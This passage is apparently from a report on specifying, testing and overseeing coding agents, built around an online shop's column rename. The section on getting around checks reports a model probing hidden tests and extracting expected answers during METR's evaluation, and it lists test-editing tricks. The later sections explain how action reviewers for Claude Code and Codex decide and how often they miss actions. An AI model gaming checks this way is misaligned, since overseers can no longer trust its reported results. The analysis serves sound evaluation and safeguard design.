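| 4 and 5 | No change to the columns | The orders service, as before |
| 6 | Stop filling `zip` | The orders service, which no longer needs permission to write to `zip` |
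| 7 | Drop `zip` | The release system, after the database engineer approves |

The agent writes the script for step 3 and the database changes for steps 1 and 7, so it can still reach the live data indirectly. If a reviewer merges a pull request that drops the column in step 1, the release system will run that change with full rights. The shop can limit this access by giving the release system an account that can't drop columns and having the engineer grant it that permission for step 7 only.

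If the database supports permissions for single columns, the engineer can also temporarily withdraw every program's permission to read `zip` before step 7. Any forgotten program that still reads the column will then fail with an error. The trial should run past the end of a month to include the accounts report. Restoring the permission takes seconds, unlike restoring a dropped column.

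## Whether agents follow what was written in advance

Writing a specification is worth the time only if it improves what the agent does. According to *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six frameworks for coding agents, Spec Kit's greatest weakness is that it depends on the agent interpreting its documents well. An agent may ignore an instruction, or follow it and still produce no better code. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with context files, which are easy to find in public repositories.

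### How often agents follow a context file

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instructions in real context files with the changes that agents later made. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories, and matched each commit to the version in force at the time. A small language model then extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. Only 44% of them directly told the agent to do something concrete that would leave a trace in the files. "Run the linter", for example, clearly tells the agent to run a program that checks code style, but the finished files don't show whether it did.

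For each of the remaining 6,552 instructions, another model wrote ten scripts to check compliance. To test the scripts, it also invented ten pairs of commits, each with one commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten scripts largely agreed with it. This left scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 had at least one relevant commit to check.

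Agents complied with the average instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions had rates close to that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Small samples explain part of this split, since half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still either always followed or never followed.

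The scripts are the study's weak point. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself. If a file called for descriptive test names "such as `test_login_fails`", a faulty script might check for that exact name and record that the agent never complied. Agents therefore probably did follow some of the instructions in the 37.3%.

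Errors also occur in the other direction, because about 62% of the accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant. The filter meant to remove such commits checks only file types. Both kinds of error push results towards 0% or 100%, so the real split may be less extreme.

### What makes an agent break a rule

Compliance varied with the type of instruction. The table leaves out some of the smaller categories.

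| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Instructions about the development process, which include rules about commit format and branch use, had the lowest compliance of the larger groups. But when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few relevant commits, only the difference in compliance between implementation details and testing remained significant.

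Copilot complied with 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code with 52.2% and Codex with 51.2%. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained in the stricter comparisons, though it is small in statistical terms. The team didn't adjust for the type of instruction, so Copilot's files may have contained easier instructions.

None of this shows that the text caused the behaviour, because an agent might have done the same without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) re-ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did by default, and used their own judgement where the runs gave no clear answer. They tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules overall, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults. Every model did worse on these rules, by 5.8 percentage points on average.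 The shop's rule to leave the `zip` column in place for weeks may well go against an agent's default, because the obvious way to do a rename is all at once.

The overall rates in *Harness-IF* are higher than the 59.8% in Voria and colleagues' study of real commits. *Harness-IF* probably tested newer models, and it used rules that could be verified and made sure each one reached the model. Another language model also judged most of the results, whereas Voria and colleagues used scripts that were often too strict.

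In ordinary work, the agent may have to find the rules first. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into an automatic check. Four models, each in two harnesses, worked on 500 tasks. The instructions told the agents where the rules were and to look there before starting, but the agents searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

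When the researchers put all the rules into one local file as short, separate statements, compliance rose by an average of 8.75 points. The agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. Agents can't rely on habits from other projects either, because even similar projects can have opposite rules. Of the web frameworks Django and Flask, Django requires an issue number in each commit message and Flask forbids one.

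*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that some projects publish their rules about AI contributions on a website or in a separate repository, where an agent working on the code can't read them. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which agents became less likely to follow rules as they wrote more code in a single session.

When two instructions conflict, where they are written affects which one an agent follows. In a small pilot with nine models, Huang and colleagues found that the models generally followed system prompts, project files and the user's own instructions over tool and skill descriptions. A team that wants a rule to apply everywhere is therefore better off putting it in the project's context file than in one tool's description.

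### Whether context files raise task success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without context files. The 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added such a file. Each agent worked once with no file, once with a file its own model had written, and once with the developers' file. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent's code passed all the tests.

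| Agent and model | No file | File by the model | File by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The differences between having a file and having none are small enough to be due to chance. The gap of about four points between the developers' files and the models' files is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). On a separate set of 300 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, model-written files lowered success by half a point, which could also easily be due to chance.

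Model-written files raised the average cost of the work by 20 to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Agents given a file ran more tests and read more of the repository's files, partly because they were following the instructions they had been given. Many of the files included an overview of the repository, but this didn't help agents reach the code they had to change any sooner.

The model-written files seem to have added little because they repeated existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation, the model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The team left Claude Code out of that test to save money. Longer files and stronger models to write them made no consistent difference. Developers' files may have done better in the main test because they are more likely to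 contain something the agent couldn't have read elsewhere.

Gloaguen and colleagues also conclude that agents generally follow context files. They measured something different from Voria and colleagues, whose finding that agents never followed 37.3% of instructions seems to contradict this. Gloaguen and colleagues counted commands, and found that agents used the Python package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Voria and colleagues looked only at finished commits, so they couldn't see which commands agents ran. The average of 1.6 also doesn't show how many tasks didn't use uv, and a project that mentions uv is probably set up for it anyway.

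A smaller replication, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found no clear effect on success. Khatri gave Claude Code 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three attempts at each. Claude Code passed 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. This is weak evidence that context files have no effect, because Khatri estimates that the experiment would have detected a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

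Khatri's account of the near misses is more useful. The agents failed because they made logic errors or chose the wrong design, and no fact in a context file would have prevented that.

The studies disagree about how files such as AGENTS.md affect runtime and token use. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which runs with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. Khatri suggests that results may differ because a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or impossible for another. That might explain differences in success, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences in runtime and token use.

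The content of the files is a better explanation. In one of Khatri's repositories, the context file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. But the experiment covered only five tasks, and Codex didn't get faster. In contrast, when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice on testing from model-written files, the cost of a run with GPT-5.2 fell by 16 to 21% and success didn't change significantly. So a file can save money by steering the agent away from slow work, or waste it by including instructions that add unnecessary work.

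These experiments measured success by whether tests passed. Tests usually don't check naming conventions or commit message format, so a context file could work as intended without affecting the score. The tasks also stayed within one repository, where an agent can find most of what it needs in the code. A context file that recorded something the code doesn't show, such as the accounts department's monthly report, could help much more than the files in these experiments did on average.

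### Grounding a specification in the repository

A specification describes one task, so the results for context files may not apply to it. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, tested GitHub's Spec Kit. They worried that an agent can write an internally consistent specification that refers to files or functions the repository doesn't have, so they added one step before each phase and one after. Before the phase, a read-only search collects relevant files, conventions and past changes. After it, a validator checks the result, for example by confirming that every file named in the plan exists. Once the code is written, the validator runs the project's tests.

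The model MiniMax-M2.5 worked in four ways on 32 feature requests in five open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. The table shows the average scores.

| | Without the added steps | With the added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Specification, plan and task list first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

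Writing the documents first raised the score by only 0.05. Grounding them in the repository added another 0.15, which was statistically significant, but the average run then took 37 minutes instead of 24. The benefit varied between projects. On Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, going straight to code scored higher (3.75) than the full process with grounding (3.44).

A model scored the results with grounding 0.15 higher, but people who compared them without knowing which was which did not prefer them. Across six tasks, they cast 19 votes for the version without grounding, 8 for the version with it, and 33 for a tie. Six tasks are too few to show that grounding made the code worse, but the votes cast doubt on the gain the model reported. The project tests couldn't distinguish the versions because nearly all of them passed in every version.

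Without any specification, the added steps raised success on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five more tasks.

Because every plan was approved automatically, the experiment is a poor test of the method as its advocates describe it, though it fairly tests specifications that nobody reads.

### When the task leaves something out

No specification is complete, so a lot depends on whether the agent notices a gap and asks about it or makes an assumption. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses versions of SWE-bench tasks that lack some of the necessary information to test whether an agent detects the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer. Interacting with a user improved results by up to 74% over working alone. If that figure is relative, as the wording suggests, an agent that solved 30 of 100 tasks alone could solve about 52 with answers. The 74% is the largest gain rather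 than the typical one, and it covers the whole exchange, so a single answered question may help less. But *Ambig-SWE* also found "critical gaps" in how the leading models of the time handled missing information.

Gloaguen and colleagues also estimated the effect of missing details by having a model rewrite the original SWE-bench issues as structured descriptions, with the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification. Without a context file, the rewrite raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Adding a context file to either version of the tasks changed the success rate by at most four percentage points. A clear task description seems to matter far more than general advice about the repository.

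However, the model that rewrote the issues was given the correct solution. It was instructed not to reveal the solution, but could still use it to identify which details mattered. A developer writing a specification in advance doesn't have the solution, so the gain of 14 to 17 points is probably close to the most that a better description could achieve on these tasks.

Agents rarely asked questions in Baumann and colleagues' session logs, and written rules about when to ask helped only partly in the Hedwig comparison. Some gaps are much easier to notice than others. If a request says that login sessions should expire but not when, the agent can see that it needs a number it doesn't have. "Rename `zip` to `postal_code`" looks complete because nothing in it suggests that another department reads the column. If the agent asks, the developer may not know either.

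Showing colleagues a list of every program that reads `zip` would also help here. The harness could block all edits until the agent has written the list, though it couldn't check whether the list was complete.

### Instructions the model reads and rules the harness enforces

The model may not follow instructions in its prompt, but an enforced rule applies whatever the model produces. Teams can enforce rules through the harness's permission settings and through the tools around the repository. A commit hook is a script that can reject a change before git saves it, and branch protection stops anyone from merging a change until it meets certain conditions.

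*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares the two approaches on similar work, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. One harness, CodeScribe, limited the number of passes through the loop, checked for repeated tool calls and protected certain files. The other setup used Claude Code with unrestricted access and stated its rules only in the prompt. One writing phase in that setup ran for 67 passes despite a limit of 30, while CodeScribe never exceeded its limit.

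Only eight runs used CodeScribe and three used Claude Code, and the harnesses differed in other ways too. Claude Code finished sooner and at lower cost, apparently because it reused notes from earlier sessions. Still, a program is the obvious choice for enforcing a limit on passes, since it can count them exactly and a model may miscount.

Enforced rules are good at preventing lapses because they still apply late in a long session or after the harness has compacted the conversation, and the agent doesn't have to find them first. A hook that checks each tool call can also catch violations that leave no trace in the finished code. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, about half of the violations happened while the agent was working, for example in how it ran the tests, and a reviewer who saw only the pull request would have missed them. If the harness returns an error message when it blocks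 an action, the agent can correct itself and continue.

Automated checks can't prevent misunderstandings. A program can stop the agent from editing a file, but blocking the edit doesn't inform the agent that the parcel carrier needs the old heading. Many rules also can't be written as checks. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from project documentation, and only 989 concerned something a program could inspect. The rest, such as a request for readable code, have to remain text.

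For the shop's rename, the division might look like this:

| Instruction | Enforced by | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run nothing on the live database | Giving the agent no account there | Nothing, as long as it can't find another way in |
| Leave the existing tests alone | Write protection on the test files | Writing useful new tests |
| Put the issue number in each commit message | A commit hook | Choosing the right issue |
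| Release the steps in order | The release system, which holds each step until the previous one is live | Putting the right changes in each step |
| Keep the carrier's file format | A test that compares the old and new files | Understanding why the heading stays `zip` |
| Ignore `zip` where it means a compressed archive | Nothing directly | All of it |

Turning a sentence into a check can introduce errors. Nearly three in ten of the scripts that Voria and colleagues examined by hand tested the wrong thing. Dang and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, but their reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample of its checks. A faulty check in a study distorts a percentage, but in a commit hook it would reject correct work every time, and the agent might then change good code to satisfy it. Somebody therefore has to test the checks on real commits before switching them on.

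Rules that express a preference may not be worth this effort. In the user study of *ZORO* (2026), a tool for making coding agents follow rules, participants enforced rules where correctness mattered and relaxed them where they wanted the agent to use its judgement. One participant, who often makes charts, strictly enforced the rules about their appearance but left those about database queries open "because I wanted the agent to have flexibility". The online shop would make the opposite choice, because a wrong database command may be harder to fix than an odd-looking chart.

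## Whether passing tests shows that a change across systems is right

An unattended run is only as reliable as the check that ends it. People who favor a checkable goal expect the check to catch most of the agent's mistakes, while those who prefer to steer the agent expect the check to miss too many.

For example, an agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a check after every step finds and repairs four in five errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the agent completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) with the same model.

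Real steps aren't independent. One misunderstanding can spoil many steps in one run while other runs have no errors, so at the same average error rate, more than 36% of runs would be flawless. The 82% figure is less certain, because a misunderstanding that gets past one check may get past all of them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent misreads the task in a way no check can detect, the 82% drops to about 74%. Even repairing every other error couldn't raise it above 90%.

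### Four passing test suites and a broken shop

Suppose an agent changes all four of the online shop's repositories, and each repository passes its own tests. Any one of these faults could still be present:

| Repository | What its tests check | A fault they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The change works on an empty test table | `postal_code` is a required column, which many databases refuse to add to a table that already holds addresses |
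| Orders service | It sends and accepts `postal_code` | Checkout pages that customers opened before the release still send `zip` |
| Website | It displays the postal code it gets from a stand-in for the orders service | The page and the stand-in both use `postalCode`, so the page ignores the real `postal_code` |
| Deployment settings | The files have a valid format | The nightly job still asks for `zip` |

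A stand-in, or mock, is a small fake program that returns prepared answers so tests can run without the real service. Here the agent updated both the page and the stand-in, and made the same spelling mistake in both. The website's tests pass because the two match.

According to Sourcegraph's *Agentic Coding in 2026*, a familiar pattern is that an agent's change looks clean, passes its tests and gets merged, but three days later another team's checks start failing because their service still expects the old version. Sourcegraph has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells code search to companies with many repositories, but academic benchmarks show much the same problem.

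### Results across repositories and services

Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents on wide-ranging changes. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collect real features and repairs that open-source developers made across repositories. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) slowed down working systems made of several services and had agents speed them up again. *SWE-Bench ProMax* consists of large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

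| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| WideSWE, by Wang and colleagues | 120 changes to two or three repositories | 42.5% solved (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) |
| CrossSWE, by Chen and colleagues | 171 changes to between two and five repositories | 58.5% solved (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| MicroPerf-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | 65 slowed-down systems | 42.0 points out of 100 |
| *SWE-Bench ProMax* | Refactorings that change 11.4 files on average | 41.2% solved |

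In WideSWE, the agent gets one request and a folder of repositories, usually including some that need no changes. Hidden tests then check each repository that needs changes. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the new behaviour works, while others already pass and must keep passing. A task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass.

The best agent fully solved at least one repository in 83% of tasks, but solved the whole task about half as often. In 48 of its 69 failures, all the tests for the new behaviour passed in one repository but not in another. About 91% of the repositories still passed all their old tests, so "the existing tests pass" would have been a poor stop condition.

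Wang and colleagues traced about 38% of this agent's failures to its failure to recognise a required change. One request called for the same policy in the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library from Sentry, the error-reporting service. The agent decided that "the target is the Go SDK", passed all 14 new tests there, and didn't change the Python or Ruby versions. In another 59% of failures, the agent edited every repository it should have but got something wrong. It hardly ever failed to make a change it had recognised as necessary, but such failures made up half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's total.

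Giving each repository its own run fixed many omissions but few mistakes. In 89 tasks where the same request made sense for each repository separately, separate runs succeeded on 12 of the 20 repositories that the joint run had left untouched, but on only five of the 53 that it had edited unsuccessfully. Overall, separate runs solved fewer tasks than joint runs (36% against 40%) and used three times as many requests to the model. They did better on bug fixes and worse on features, perhaps because a new feature depends more on the other repository.

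These results also allow a rough test of whether success in one repository is independent of success in the other. If it were, the best agent, which succeeded in 63.1% of repositories in the two-repository tasks, would have solved about 40% of the tasks. It solved 43%, so multiplying the rates is a reasonable first guess here, but in CrossSWE it gives too low an estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 64.6% of the time when only one of two repositories needed changing. Multiplying would give about 42% for tasks where both did, but the model solved 58.5% of them. Working on one repository may have helped it with the other.

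Chen and colleagues chose their tasks by testing every combination of old and new versions. With two repositories, there are four combinations, and they kept a task only if the new behaviour worked with both changes in place and failed in the other three. In one example, a login program has to keep several cookies as a list, and the gateway that receives the list has to send each cookie on separately, so neither change is useful without the other. The most common reason for failure was that the agent's changes didn't fit together, which accounted for 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures.

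CrossSWE's higher scores partly reflect a newer model. The agent also gets only the repositories it has to change, so it can't overlook one among many. The benchmark grades only the finished state, so an agent that renamed `zip` everywhere at once could get full marks even though the live shop would fail halfway through the release.

MicroPerf-Bench rebuilds and runs the whole system. A solution scores zero if it breaks a test or takes a forbidden shortcut, such as switching off security checks. Otherwise, the score is the percentage of the added slowdown that the agent removes. For example, if a flaw added for the benchmark raises the average response time from 100 to 200 milliseconds and the agent gets it down to 158, the solution scores 42. The most common failure was a change that kept everything working but made the system no faster. The agents could run the speed test themselves but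 were not told to. Zhang and colleagues used GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the strongest current models might do better.

Part of the difficulty is finding the right code. Sourcegraph's *CodeScaleBench* has 370 tasks drawn from more than 40 repositories, including very large ones such as Linux and Kubernetes. With ordinary local tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 12.7% of the files on the answer list. With Sourcegraph's search tools instead of a local copy of the code, it found more, but still only 27.7%. The average cost per task also fell, from $0.73 to $0.51. But Haiku is a small model, another agent compiled the answer list, and Sourcegraph was testing its own product.

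### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A change can pass its tests even though the people who maintain the code would reject it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 pull requests written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that engineers had screened for quality. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they weren't told who had written each change.

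The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such verdicts vary. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainers' review than under automated tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke different code or didn't solve the problem.

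The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise in response to the reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections, so the result is more a reason for caution about test scores than evidence of a limit on what agents can do. The human changes in the sample averaged about 17 lines, and a change as large as the shop's has more places where such faults could go unnoticed.

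### Tests that reject correct work

Correct code can also fail a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

The most common fault was that tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

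OpenAI audited only tasks its model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it means at least 16% of all 500 tasks were faulty, well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, which would help them guess a name like `get_annotation`.

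OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict or descriptions that mislead the agent, while others have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers found weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, and the review by agents found them in 4.1%. The best models had scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

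In an unattended run, a weak test lets the agent stop too early, and an overly strict one can make it use up its budget on code that was already right.

### Getting around the check

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

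| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the results for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

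A team that saw only the passes would believe the agent could handle tasks nearly seven working weeks long, but the stricter count supports little more than one long day. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other ways of getting around a check, such as editing the tests or their expected results, and writing code that recognises the examples in the tests. Write protection prevents the edits, but the agent can still write code that recognises the examples.

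### Contract tests

A contract test checks what two programs expect of each other. In the "consumer-driven" version, the program that uses a service records the requests it makes and the answers it needs. The service's own test suite then sends those requests to the real service and compares the answers. The website's contract with the orders service might include two examples:

- The website requests a saved address and gets back a `postal_code` field containing text or nothing.
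- The website saves an address in Hong Kong without a postal code, and the orders service accepts it.

If the website's contract specified `postalCode`, the orders service would fail the test before anyone merged the change. The shop should keep the contract of every version still in use, including the checkout pages that customers opened before the release, so that the orders service fails its tests if it stops accepting `zip` too soon.

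The evidence for using contract tests with coding agents is mostly indirect, as there seems to be no experiment yet that compares agents with and without them. Contract tests address the mismatches that Chen and colleagues found to be the most common failure. In a WideSWE task on the automation software Ansible, an agent that could read both repositories used the right names for a database table and its time field. An agent that saw only one repository guessed both names incorrectly. A contract test would probably have caught this mistake.

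Having an agent write the contract has its own risks. *RESTifAI* (2025) cites an earlier tool that used a language model to write tests for web services, and only 57.3% of the tool's tests ran successfully. A contract that records the wrong agreement is harder to notice than a test that doesn't run, and another Sentry task from WideSWE shows how this could happen. The agent had the sending and receiving programs pass an error's name as plain text, although the request called for a structured record with separate fields. The two programs agreed with each other, and the receiver passed all 18 of the agent's local tests for it, but it passed only one of the six hidden tests of the new behaviour.

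The examples in a contract should come from messages that the live programs already exchange, or from someone who knows what the other program needs. Contract tests also cover only programs that have a contract, so they would not catch a break in the accounts department's monthly report unless the report had its own.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of customers while the old one serves the rest. The team compares errors and response times, and gradually increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This can expose faults that nobody thought to test for, but a few customers run into them.

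Rare faults take time to appear. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 orders a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, which has a fault affecting one order in 100. The fault has about a 40% chance of appearing on the first day (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about a 97% chance of appearing within a week.

There is also little direct evidence on staged releases of agents' work. MicroPerf-Bench supports the general idea, since many changes that passed every functional test proved useless when someone measured the running system. The Bun rewrite passed its whole test suite but still had 19 regressions, which also suggests that live use reveals problems that tests miss.

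The shop can prepare with its `check-rename` script, which tests mixed versions much as Chen and colleagues did. If each of the four repositories changed only once, there would be 16 possible mixes of old and new versions, but a release in a fixed order would pass through only five of them. The shop's release has seven steps, so there are eight states to test. In the early states, the test should look for the old behaviour, because customers still need to check out before `postal_code` is in use.

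Staging is less useful for the database, because the old and new programs share one address table, and the shop can't drop the `zip` column for only 5% of customers. The nightly job also runs once for the whole shop, so the shop has to rely on comparing the old and new files to check that job.

### Tests hidden from the agent

An agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents visible tests for individual features and withheld tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the hidden tests exposed failures. In some programs, each feature worked alone but didn't share its data with the others. In the worst cases, the agent's code looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

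The shop's rename could have a fault of the first kind. Suppose the visible tests check separately that the orders service writes each new address to both columns and that the script copies old values from `zip` to `postal_code`, and both tests pass. In the live shop, the script reads an old postal code, the customer changes the address a moment later, and the script then overwrites the new code in `postal_code` with the old one. The parcel goes to the wrong place once the programs start reading that column. A hidden test that changes an address while the script is running would catch this. The fix is for the script to fill in only blank values, using a single database command that both checks and writes.

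The agent must also not have access to the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about METR's hidden tests through its own submissions. In Sourcegraph's experiment, Claude searched the repository's history and recovered source files that were supposed to be missing. Wang and colleagues apply the agent's changes to a clean copy of the code and only then add the hidden tests. The shop could keep its hidden tests in a repository that the agent has no account for, and run them once the agent reports that it is done. If every error message goes back to the agent, it gradually learns what the tests contain, so the shop should hold some tests back for the final check.

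*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test is not by itself evidence of cheating. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or the test may be wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct the hidden tests for 88 of their 120 tasks, mostly because the tests required details such as the exact wording of an error message. Somebody should therefore read a failing test before sending the agent back to work.

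## What approval prompts, automatic reviewers and code review catch

Tests check code that already exists, so they can't stop an agent from running a command that deletes a table on the live database. Agents also need safeguards that can stop such a command before it does harm, such as permission prompts, sandboxes or an action reviewer, which is a second model that approves or blocks commands in a person's place. Claude Code began using an action reviewer by default in August 2026. Code review happens after the agent has finished, and people now have far more code to read.

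### Permission modes and rules

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions such as starting a subagent | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands | Code the developer is reviewing anyway |
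| Plan | Reading, plus commands the action reviewer approves | Exploring before a change |
| Auto | Everything the action reviewer doesn't block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved tools; Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt | Scripts that run with nobody present |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Besides allow rules, teams can add ask rules, which make Claude Code ask for approval, and deny rules, which block a command even in bypass mode.

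Permission rules can't express most of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in permission controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the security rules, but only about a third of its matches were right when checked against a sample of 180 labelled by two people, so the true share may be nearer 6%. A permission rule can block a particular command or file path, but it can't detect a password in a change, which "never commit secrets" would require.

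### How Claude Code's action reviewer decides

An action reviewer can interpret a rule like that, but it sometimes gets it wrong. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the reviewer. Reads and searches skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the developer can inspect them later. Narrow allow rules, such as one for a code formatter, also let actions through without review. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let almost anything through. The reviewer checks the remaining actions, which include other shell commands, the use of outside services and the creation of subagents.

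The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the results of earlier tool calls. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again with more reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as mass deletions, production deployments and changes that skip review, unless the user has asked for them. Even if the user asks Claude to send code or passwords to an outside service, the reviewer blocks it, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After a block, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way. The ordinary approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

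Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

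Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. In an independent test on ambiguous requests, the miss rate was higher than Anthropic's own figure.

The online shop's rename is ambiguous in this way. Suppose a developer writes "finish the rename" while some programs still read `zip`. Dropping the `zip` column is arguably part of the request. The reviewer might block the command because it changes a production database, or it might treat the message as consent. If the agent renames the heading in the parcel carrier's file, the reviewer won't check the change, because it is an ordinary edit inside the project.

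### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies more on its sandbox. In the usual setting, the agent can edit files and run commands within certain folders but has no network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a person normally decides when the agent asks to go further, for instance to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere. With Auto-review switched on, a separate agent decides instead, and the sandbox stays the same. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, this one sees the main agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls.

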